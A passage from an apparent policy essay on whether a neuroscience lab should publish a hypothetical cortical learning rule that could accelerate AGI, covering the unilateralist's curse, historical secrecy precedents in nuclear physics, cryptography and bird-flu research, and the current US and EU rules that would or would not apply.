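NIH accepts ethical, legal and technical reasons for limiting access to data. Its examples mostly concern the privacy and consent of research participants, or existing laws and agreements, and none concerns speeding up AI. A laboratory that foresees this risk should raise it in its data-sharing plan, before it has any data, because changing an approved plan requires NIH's agreement.

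### Dividing one paper

Suppose the layer 5 laboratory made its discovery while studying a childhood learning disability. Mice with the responsible mutation have too little of one protein at their layer 5 synapses, and they lose old skills whenever they learn new ones. A drug that doctors already prescribe for something else largely corrects this. The draft paper includes the drug result, the equation and the code. It comes with recordings from the affected mice and measurements of 40,000 synapses in healthy mice before and after each day of training. NIH paid for the work, and the award has 18 months left.

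A doctor planning a trial needs to know the drug, the dose and the age at which it works, but has no use for the equation. The laboratory could therefore divide the paper like this:

| Part | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drug result | Publish now | Delay would harm patients |
| Recordings from affected mice | Release with the drug result | Readers need them to check it, and NIH expects them |
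| Synapse measurements from healthy mice | Hold until the award ends, and ask NIH about restricted access | Anyone could test possible learning rules against them |
| Equation | Make a sealed record, tell a few safety researchers, reconsider in six months | It is the most useful part to an AI developer |
| Code and trained network | Keep on the laboratory's own computers | They show that the rule works and save others the effort of building it |

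The parts cannot be separated completely. The drug paper has to name the protein, which shows a competitor where to look, and it needs healthy mice for comparison. If its argument depends on the 40,000 synapses, the laboratory will have to release those measurements too. To withhold them, the authors would have to rely on behaviour and protein levels, which would make the paper less convincing. They should tell the editor what they have left out and why, because a referee who knows only part of the evidence may be misled about the rest.

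The laboratory can test the division before it submits anything. It could give the drug paper, the data it plans to release, last year's conference abstract and the public grant summary to a neuroscientist from another university who has agreed to keep the material confidential. The neuroscientist would have a week to try to recover the equation with the help of an AI agent. The agent should run on the laboratory's own computers, because using a company's service would send the material to an AI developer. If the neuroscientist succeeds, the laboratory should remove whatever revealed the equation and repeat the test with someone new.

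## Should one laboratory decide alone?

The layer 5 laboratory can divide its paper carefully and still fail to keep the equation secret, because another laboratory may find the same equation and publish it. If five laboratories have it, the one most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning parties can take a step alone, someone will do so more often than is best. The parties in their model all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what that is.

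The idea comes from auctions. If twenty companies bid for an oil field and each honestly estimates its worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. Publication can work the same way. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

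### How often somebody gets it wrong

Suppose five laboratories have the rule, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%

If five laboratories hold the same dangerous finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 41%. For ten laboratories the chance is 65%, even though each is just as careful, because there are more chances for one to make the mistake. If the five agreed to publish only when at least three of them thought it safe, three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would fall to about 0.9%.

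A stricter rule isn't always better, because laboratories can also be too cautious. Suppose the result is useful, perhaps to stroke patients, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any one of the five can veto publication, they block the result 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse, except that one laboratory can block publication rather than cause it. In one of their examples, the goddess of the underworld would have released the Norse god Baldr if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

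| How many of five must agree to publish | Harmful result gets out | Useful result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

If harmful and useful results are equally common, requiring four votes is better than requiring three only when a wrong release does more than nine times as much damage as a wrong refusal. Requiring all five makes sense only when a wrong release does more than 729 times as much damage. Someone who thinks the rule could lead to human extinction may well believe the difference is that large, but should say so before asking for a veto.

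These figures assume independent judgments, but laboratories in one field read the same reviews and go to the same conferences. Shared opinions weaken the curse, but they also reduce the benefit of voting. If all five laboratories follow one expert, they are right or wrong together, so every rule in the table gives a 10% error in both columns. In a milder case, there might be a 5% chance of a shared mistake that leads all five to call a harmful result safe, with separate mistakes making up the rest of each laboratory's 10%. The chance that at least one publishes then falls from 41% to 27.5%, but the chance that a majority approves rises from 0.9% to 5.1%.

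The 10% is a simplification too. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error, so fewer parties misjudge something very harmful than something slightly harmful. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one of five parties goes ahead is 58%. If the true value is −3, the chance is 0.7%. The curse is therefore mostly a problem when the harm is slight, unless estimates vary a lot. With a true value of −3 and errors three times as large, the chance is 58% again. Estimates of what a cortical learning rule would do to AI vary enormously, so some laboratory could decide to publish even a very harmful one.

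### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Sharing data and reasoning may not bring the laboratories to agreement. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree after hearing all the facts, and that sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all. The layer 5 laboratory, for example, can't ask four rivals whether its equation is dangerous without giving them the equation.

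A laboratory can also correct its own judgment without talking to anyone, much as an experienced bidder offers less than their estimate. Suppose it considers the rule equally likely to be safe or harmful before examining it, and then judges it safe. With a 10% error rate, it can be 90% confident. But if the other four have the rule too, its decision changes the outcome only when all of them have decided against publishing. In that case, one laboratory has judged the rule safe and four have judged it harmful, so the odds are 729 to 1 that it is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to estimates on a continuous scale and find that two parties should each require an estimate about half a standard deviation above zero before acting, and four parties a full standard deviation.

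Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation in practice. In neuroscience, the other laboratories' silence is also hard to interpret. They may have judged the rule harmful, but more likely they haven't found it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with starting the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

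The remaining remedy is to let a group decide, even if the laboratory still thinks the group is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one party or to the whole group would work. They show that letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though nobody would accept that rule and a tall person can be mistaken. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and customs, or to hold a majority vote among those able to publish. If a vote is impossible, the laboratory could imagine one and publish only if it expects that most of the others would approve. An author can do that today without telling anyone, although people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

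### When deference does harm

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands. The post notes that dissenters already face lost funding, lost promotion and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things, so they hardly need another reason to hesitate. It says people who oppose an action should argue from specific harms.

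Bostrom and colleagues largely concede that acting alone has sometimes done good in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against it. But they suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also think that science now honours whoever is original and first, so scientists may have little bias left against acting alone.

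*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a better way to tell the cases apart, based on whether later checks would catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials are designed to catch them. Society has few such protections against very rare disasters, in poorly regulated fields or for new technologies, and Armstrong says future AI fits all three descriptions. By that standard, the epilepsy laboratory should ignore the curse, since doctors will test its gene therapy for years before patients receive it. A laboratory with a new learning rule should still take the curse into account, because anyone can put a published rule into a product without running a trial.

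A group can also hold on to a mistake. A commenter on the forum post imagines that 90% of people take their opinions on a subject from one guru. The guru's opinion would then win a vote by a large majority, even if the other 10% had thought about the subject independently and all disagreed. The commenter advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". In practice, advisers should write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's.

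Consulting more people also makes a leak more likely. Suppose a laboratory has found a rule that would be harmful to release, each person who judges it has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it safe, and each outside adviser has a 2% chance of leaking it. If the author decides alone, the rule gets out 10% of the time. If the author and two advisers decide by majority, the combined chance of a wrong decision or a leak is 6.6%. With four advisers it rises to 8.6%, and with six to 11.7%, which is worse than asking nobody. The 2% is invented, but the pattern favours asking very few people about the rule itself, while many more can discuss the general question.

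The hardest objection is that most neuroscientists may not share the worry. In slides for the National Academies, a presenter who had worked on MICrONS asked why the project couldn't make a bigger impact on AI, and whether it was worth spending millions on neuroscience experiments to advance AI. People with that experience will vote to publish almost anything. Their opinion is evidence, because they have watched an ambitious project fail to change AI. But it is based on maps and recordings, so it is weaker evidence about a rule that already works in an artificial network. Neuroscientists are also better judges of whether such a rule is correct than of what an AI company would do with it.

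The result of a vote therefore depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who gave up the ability because they thought the action was wrong. Byrnes, for example, would have no vote in a poll of laboratories that had reverse-engineered the neocortex. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether to include a party that wants a vote but will go ahead whatever the result. A company such as Flourish might be in that position, because its investors expect a product.

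### Comparing the possible deciders

Nobody who could make the decision has the right knowledge, a neutral interest and the power to enforce it.

| Decider | What it knows | What it stands to gain or lose | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The result in detail, but usually little about AI development | Papers, jobs and credit for being first | Can hold back a draft, but can't silence colleagues or rivals |
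| University | Its contracts and rules, rarely the science | Prestige, grants and patent income | Conditions on laboratories, within the limits of academic freedom |
| Company | The result and how to sell it | Profit, from secrecy or from a product | Staff contracts, but nothing outside the company |
| Funder | The plans of many laboratories | Credit for discoveries and blame for scandals | Grant terms, if it sets them before the work starts |
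| Journal | The finished paper and the referees' opinions | Readers, prestige and often fees | Can refuse a paper, which the author can then post elsewhere |
| Learned society | The field and the people in it | Its members' goodwill | Little beyond codes of conduct and persuasion |
| State | Sometimes secret intelligence, but little about the cortex | Security, and perhaps the technology for itself | Laws, within its borders |

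Some scientists would say they may make scientific decisions without morally judging how people will probably use the results. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view "scientific isolationism". It is easier to defend if somebody else judges those uses, but usually nobody does when an author posts a learning rule as a preprint.

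*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) argues that authors and publishers will sometimes release dangerous work if left to themselves. Scientists need publications for their careers, publishers need them for profit, and neither group has the classified information that a security judgment may require. Donald Kennedy, then editor of *Science*, said he would have published a 2005 paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus even if government advisers had voted against it. Classified information matters less for judging a cortical algorithm, because the risk depends mainly on what AI developers could do with it, and an intelligence agency may know no more about that than an AI engineer does.

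Governments tend to be too cautious. Evans and colleagues explain that people blame a regulator for a disaster it failed to prevent but seldom thank it for a discovery it allowed, so it has reason to exaggerate dangers and undervalue benefits. Researchers who can't predict its decisions will also avoid harmless projects. *The dual use of research ethics committees* calls the threat to academic freedom an obvious drawback of state control, though it adds that scientists can often confirm a result without making everything public.

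Evans and colleagues still accept censorship in exceptional cases and propose safeguards against its abuse. The body that decides should be independent of elected politicians and of the agency that pays for the research. Before suppressing a result, it should have to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest, covers no more than necessary and is the mildest measure that would work. A ban on publishing the layer 5 equation might pass that test, but a ban on research into cortical learning would not.

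A country also can't bind other countries. Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told a National Academies workshop that no single international institution has the mandate and capacity to oversee dual-use biotechnology. If each country decides for itself, the unilateralist's curse also applies to countries, because the one with the most favorable view of the research will allow it.

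Funders seem best placed to make general rules, because they can set terms before anyone has a result to protect and can apply the same terms to many laboratories. But they are badly placed to judge an unexpected finding in the fourth year of a grant, because only the author knows about it in time. The author therefore has to raise the question of whether to publish, even if somebody else should make the final decision.

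### Should the public have a say?

If a learning rule did help to bring about a dangerous AGI, most of the people harmed would never have heard of the research on layer 5. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three parties able to act want to go ahead, but nearly all of the millions of people affected think the action would be harmful. They suggest that it might be morally better to count the views of those millions, but they leave the question open.

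The principle is hard to reject, but it doesn't automatically favour secrecy. The public also includes stroke patients and parents of children with epilepsy, who are harmed by delay. Millions of people can't vote on an equation without learning that it exists, but they could have a say in the policy. A funder could give a randomly chosen panel of citizens several invented cases, including one like the layer 5 paper, and ask how much risk would justify how long a delay. It could also appoint lay members to the committee that handles real cases. Britain's regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research already does this, and by law at least half its members must come from outside those professions. Lay members couldn't check the equation, but they could ask whether wanting a famous paper had affected the professor's estimate of the risk.

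Any national panel would still leave out most of the people at risk, since an AGI built in California could affect someone in Kenya. This is a reason to include other countries where possible, but it is a poor argument for leaving the decision to five people in one laboratory.

### What an author can do now

Few universities have an office that handles this problem, so an author will have to put together a review from the people available. The order in which the author consults them matters, because the author can share more later but can't take back what has been shared. The author should stop at any step where the answer is clear, as it will be for nearly every paper.

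1. Write a private note before talking to anyone. It should give the date, what the result does, the four estimates (whether it is right, whether developers would use it, how soon others would find it, and whether the brain-based route would win), and what the author stands to gain from publishing. Postpone any preprint, conference abstract or code release until the process is finished.

2. Ask the co-authors and the head of the laboratory. They already know the result, so this reveals nothing new. Each should write down separate estimates before the group meets. Ask them to agree in writing to keep quiet until a fixed date, usually a few weeks away, and record anyone who refuses.

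3. Ask the university's research-integrity or biosafety officer, and then the funder's programme officer, about duties and deadlines. Tell them only that the work may have produced a general learning method with risks outside medicine. Ask first whether the university might have to release emails or notes under a freedom-of-information request. Record the advice and any obligation to share data.

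4. Ask an AI engineer with no stake in the paper and someone who works on AI safety, separately and in confidence. Describe what the rule achieves, such as fifty tasks learned without forgetting, but not the mechanism or the layer. Ask both for numbers as well as opinions. The safety researcher may be inclined to see danger and the engineer to dismiss it, so record each one's employer and interests.

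5. Show the equation to two people at most, and only if the decision depends on it. One should be a neuroscientist who isn't competing for the same result, and the other should understand how developers train large models. The two people from step 4 may do if they have the right knowledge. Meet in person, leave no copies, and don't put the material into an outside company's AI service. Record exactly what each person saw.

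6. Let a small group make the decision. The author, one co-author, the head of the laboratory and the two advisers who saw the equation would make five. Before anyone votes, they should agree how many votes publication needs and promise to accept the result, including a result in favour of publishing. They should vote in writing before discussing the case, then discuss it and vote again, and keep both sets of votes. They can vote on each part of the paper separately.

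7. Tell the journal last, and explain any omission to the editor before the manuscript goes to referees.

The author should keep the whole record offline, including the reasons for the decision, the minority's objections, a date for reconsidering it, and the evidence that would change it before then. If a competitor publishes the rule, the group should meet that week.

The author can also approach rival laboratories, as long as the question is about policy. A learned society could ask every group studying cortical learning what it would do if it found a learning rule that worked in artificial networks, and whether it would accept a majority vote. If the society asks before anyone admits to having such a rule, the answers reveal no secret. The author would also no longer have to guess how the other laboratories would vote.

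## Which bodies could review such results, and how earlier reviews went

An author who follows those seven steps gets a single review, from people who may never have done one. A standing body could apply the same standard to every laboratory and would improve with practice. Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have all tried something similar. In all three cases, the American reviewers could make requests but could not forbid publication.

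### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about such a reaction since 1933, years before anyone knew of a suitable element. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, describes a plan that Szilard sent to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935. Under the plan, physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

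News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* suggesting that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately, and not publish if splitting uranium released neutrons. He also told Joliot that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Joliot's group found the neutrons and published in March.

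The Columbia physicists had found them too. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority view at a meeting with Szilard and Edward Teller and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them while manuscripts circulated among cooperating laboratories in four countries. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

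Joliot replied, "My opinion is to publish now." He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted by two refugees. If others published first, his team might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power. He expected copies to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken news release had made matters worse by suggesting that Americans had already announced his discovery. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US history, attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's account is more convincing because he used the French team's papers and recollections.

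In April 1939, Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. One refusal had ended the plan to withhold such results, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

Physicists did censor themselves a year later, again without government help. When Szilard raised secrecy with the official uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By then Fermi and Herbert Anderson were finding that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. George Pegram, Columbia's senior physicist, asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper in which Turner had unknowingly predicted what turned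 out to be the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium.

But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that described the first step on that route. They had seen no connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had become chair of a subcommittee on uranium papers at the National Research Council. Breit asked journal editors to send him anything on fission. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and held the rest. He promised the authors eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject.

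Weart thinks that publishing the carbon number might have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon wrongly later in 1940 and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German army scientists knew purer carbon would work but thought it too expensive. If so, the secret mattered less. Soviet physicists other than Flyorov also drew conclusions from the silence. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes a Soviet colleague's recollection that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince them that a bomb was under way.

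A laboratory that has found a cortical learning rule faces similar pressures, because rivals are close behind and a junior researcher needs the publication. Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back their work. The McMillan and Abelson paper is the most useful parallel, because it shows that careful authors may not recognise what their measurement means to people in another field. A neuroscience review would therefore need to include people who build AI.

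The physicists had a stronger motive to cooperate than neuroscientists do. Breit's plan succeeded as the German army was overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. Neuroscientists have no common enemy, and many doubt there is any danger. Breit also had an easier task because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, whereas neuroscientists can post preprints without going through a journal editor.

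### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s university researchers began inventing strong codes, and the agency feared that publication would help foreign governments. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the conflict began. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional society that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms-export law. The society held the symposium anyway, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back the presenters in court. The Patent Office then imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida had invented at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. He faced two years in prison if he disclosed how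 it worked. After protests, the order was lifted within months.

The government's legal position was weaker than these threats implied. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that the Justice Department concluded in a 1978 memorandum that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they blocked scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector. The memorandum did not bind other departments, and the NSA continued to claim the power to block such disclosures.

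The agency's director then asked for a compromise, and the American Council on Education convened a nine-member group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review. Its members had no security clearance, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They recommended that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it proposed. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Taking part and complying would both be voluntary. Davida, the only dissenter, thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

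By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and objected to two, and the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce nevertheless wrote that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. He took that phrase from a 1982 book, so it may describe the scheme's first months. In a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, 46 is a respectable number, but it does not show how many of the most sensitive papers were never submitted for review.

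The scheme also depended on keeping papers from people who disagreed with it. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported that Xerox had delayed publishing a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish, but the agency said it had no record of a review. One of the colleagues checking the paper disliked the restriction and gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world and could not be prosecuted for it. An NSA spokeswoman told Markoff that the agency approved about 93% of the papers submitted to it.

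The open researchers eventually won, and banks, shops and messaging services now rely on the kind of encryption that worried the NSA. Secrecy also did not stop others from finding the same ideas. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals-intelligence agency, devised one of the best-known methods in 1973, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently four years later. The British government did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

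This precedent is the closest of the three to the layer 5 rule in form, because a code is also mathematics that anyone can copy for free and that can protect people as well as harm them. But Wallerstein warned that cryptography was unusual. It had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and a government agency that used cryptography every day and could tell which papers mattered. No agency has such experience with brain algorithms. The NSA could also say exactly what it stood to lose, since a new code might stop it reading a foreign message next month, while a reviewer of the layer 5 rule could only describe a long chain of events that might lead to harm.

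### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. While *Science* and *Nature* were considering their papers, the US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts. In December the government asked both journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. It wasn't binding, but both journals held the papers, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. NIH had paid for both studies, which presumably gave the request some weight.

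The board reversed itself at the end of March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers and clarified that the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Some members also feared that countries that share flu samples would resent the United States for hiding useful results. The board voted unanimously to release Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to release Fouchier's after further corrections. The six dissenters thought his manuscript would directly enable misuse in the near term.

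The board's original plan also required a way to share the missing details with health officials who had a genuine need for them. The government was working on one, but three months later it still wasn't ready, partly because of unresolved legal questions. Sharing results with only a few people, like releasing them in stages, requires somebody who can run the process.

Meanwhile, the Dutch government used export law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. He applied for a licence under protest and received it in late April. Both papers were in print by the end of June, about six months after the American request. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused them, though that doesn't prove the board was wrong to worry.

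The main lesson for neuroscience is to identify such problems early in the research, as NSABB wrote, rather than when a manuscript is ready. By the time NSABB saw Fouchier's paper, he had already described the work at a conference. The 12–6 vote also showed that a panel of specialists can disagree about whether a paper is dangerous, even with full access to the data and the authors.

The comparison is less helpful for weighing the harm of publishing against the harm of withholding. Officials monitoring poultry markets had an immediate use for a list of mutations, but no hospital currently needs the layer 5 equation. Reviewers of a virus can also test how lethal it is in ferrets, while reviewers of a learning rule have no equivalent animal test.

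### What the law covers now

The table shows which rules would apply to the layer 5 laboratory's paper if the laboratory were at an American university and had NIH funding. The text below explains the less obvious answers.

| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Effect on the layer 5 paper |
|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 (US, 1985) | Federally funded fundamental research | Favours publication |
| US export controls | Goods, software and technical information going abroad | None on research meant for open publication |
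| Invention Secrecy Act (US, 1951) | Patent applications | Possible secrecy order if the laboratory applies for a patent |
| Policy on high-risk life sciences (US, 2026) | Federally funded biology | None on the equation, but some on the experiments |
| AI Act (EU) | AI systems and models | None |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies that signed | None |
| State AI laws (California and New York) | Developers of the largest models | None |

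NSDD-189, a directive signed by President Reagan, defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government should leave such results unrestricted as far as possible and classify them if national security requires control. Officials are unlikely to classify an equation about synapses, because President Obama's 2009 executive order bars them from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. It is also difficult to restrict a result without classifying it, because NSDD-189 rules out restrictions on reporting unclassified research unless a statute provides for them. However, a later president can override the directive, which universities treat as more permanent than it is.

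American export rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. In 2018 the Commerce Department listed "brain modelling" as an example of the AI technologies it was considering controlling, but even if it had done so, the exclusion for published information would have protected the paper. If a laboratory decides to keep its equation secret, the work could fall under export controls because the laboratory no longer intends to publish it. The laboratory should therefore ask the university's export officer before emailing the equation to an adviser abroad.

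A secrecy order under patent law can cover work the government did not fund, as Davida found, and even work by foreigners. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes how three Israeli computer scientists received a secrecy order when they applied for an American patent on a method of proving identity, although they had already presented the method at conferences. The order was lifted after powerful people and, apparently, the NSA intervened.

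### American rules on dual-use biology

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that a 2024 policy on dual-use biology was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, but they took more than fourteen months.

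The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. The policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas the earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). An independent, government-wide body reviews borderline projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years.

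The new US policy on gain-of-function research covers biological agents, and a learning rule is not one. Fleetwood, writing in a newsletter hostile to the policy (*New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*), reports that the term means a microorganism, infectious material or other component that can cause death, disease and harm. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, says that purely computational work is allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". He also says that the White House will set up a group to monitor where biology meets AI. That group could in principle consider brain algorithms, but its subject is the use of AI in biology, while the layer 5 problem concerns the use of biology to advance AI.

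The policy will still affect the laboratory. According to Mondaq, institutions must check all their life sciences research against the criteria, so someone at the university will have to assess the layer 5 project. Neuroscientists often trace connections with modified rabies viruses, and one of the listed outcomes is a change in which cells or species an agent infects. The assessor might therefore review the tracing virus but not the equation. A partner in a country of concern could also make the project ineligible for federal funds, regardless of its findings. Since the university already has to do the assessment, adding a question about learning algorithms would take little extra work.

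### Why the AI laws miss it

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A paper isn't an AI system anyway. A company that built a product on the paper would have duties under the Act, but by then the equation would be public.

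The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Neither Flourish nor any university signed it.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of very large models. California sets the line at 10²⁶ operations of computing during training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Both thresholds assume that dangerous systems need enormous amounts of computing. A good graphics card performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would take about

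10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or 3,200 years

to reach California's line, and 320 years to reach Europe's. If a cortical learning rule allowed a small company to train a very capable system on a few hundred cards in a month, that system would fall below both. The better the rule is, the less these laws would notice it. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but then they would include many harmless models. They could also define the threshold by what a system can do, which is harder to measure before training.

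### Proposals from neuroethics and AI governance

Ethicists who have considered the misuse of neuroscience have mostly focused on harms other than those from AGI. In 2018 the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that ended in 2023, published an opinion on "responsible dual use", which concerns political, security, intelligence and military uses of brain research. Those categories would include a brain-inspired weapon, but not a well-meaning company building a system it can't control.

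In the United States, advisers to the BRAIN Initiative, the federal programme for brain research tools, published eight guiding principles the same year. One is that researchers should attend to possible malign uses of their tools, and the others cover matters such as safety, privacy of brain data and fair access. None is about AGI. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology is mainly about protecting people's minds from intrusion.

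AI governance researchers Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, propose that language-model research should go through a review like the one for dangerous biology. They find a digital counterpart for each of the seven kinds of experiment that NSABB listed in 2007. For example, the counterpart of making a germ resistant to treatment is making a system's behaviour unpredictable or hard to detect. They suggest reserving the term "dual use" for technology with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through "malevolent or negligent use", a definition that also covers careless developers.

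Their proposal would apply to a company that trains a language model with the layer 5 rule, but it was not written for the neuroscientists who discover the rule. The definition of dual-use research it adopts fits their work poorly, because it covers only results that could be "directly diverted" or pose a threat, and a learning rule is only one part of a working system. Extending the proposal to neuroscience would require a definition broad enough to include such rules but not every paper on memory.

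The neuroethics documents leave out AGI, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis discuss AI but not brain research. Germany has committees that could consider both. Its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, run a joint committee on security-relevant research in all subjects, and many German universities have a local ethics committee for the same purpose. A neuroscientist in Munich could already take the layer 5 paper to one of these committees. They only advise, and they were created to address misuse. Whether they have members who could judge a learning rule would vary by university.

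### How a review body for neuroscience might work

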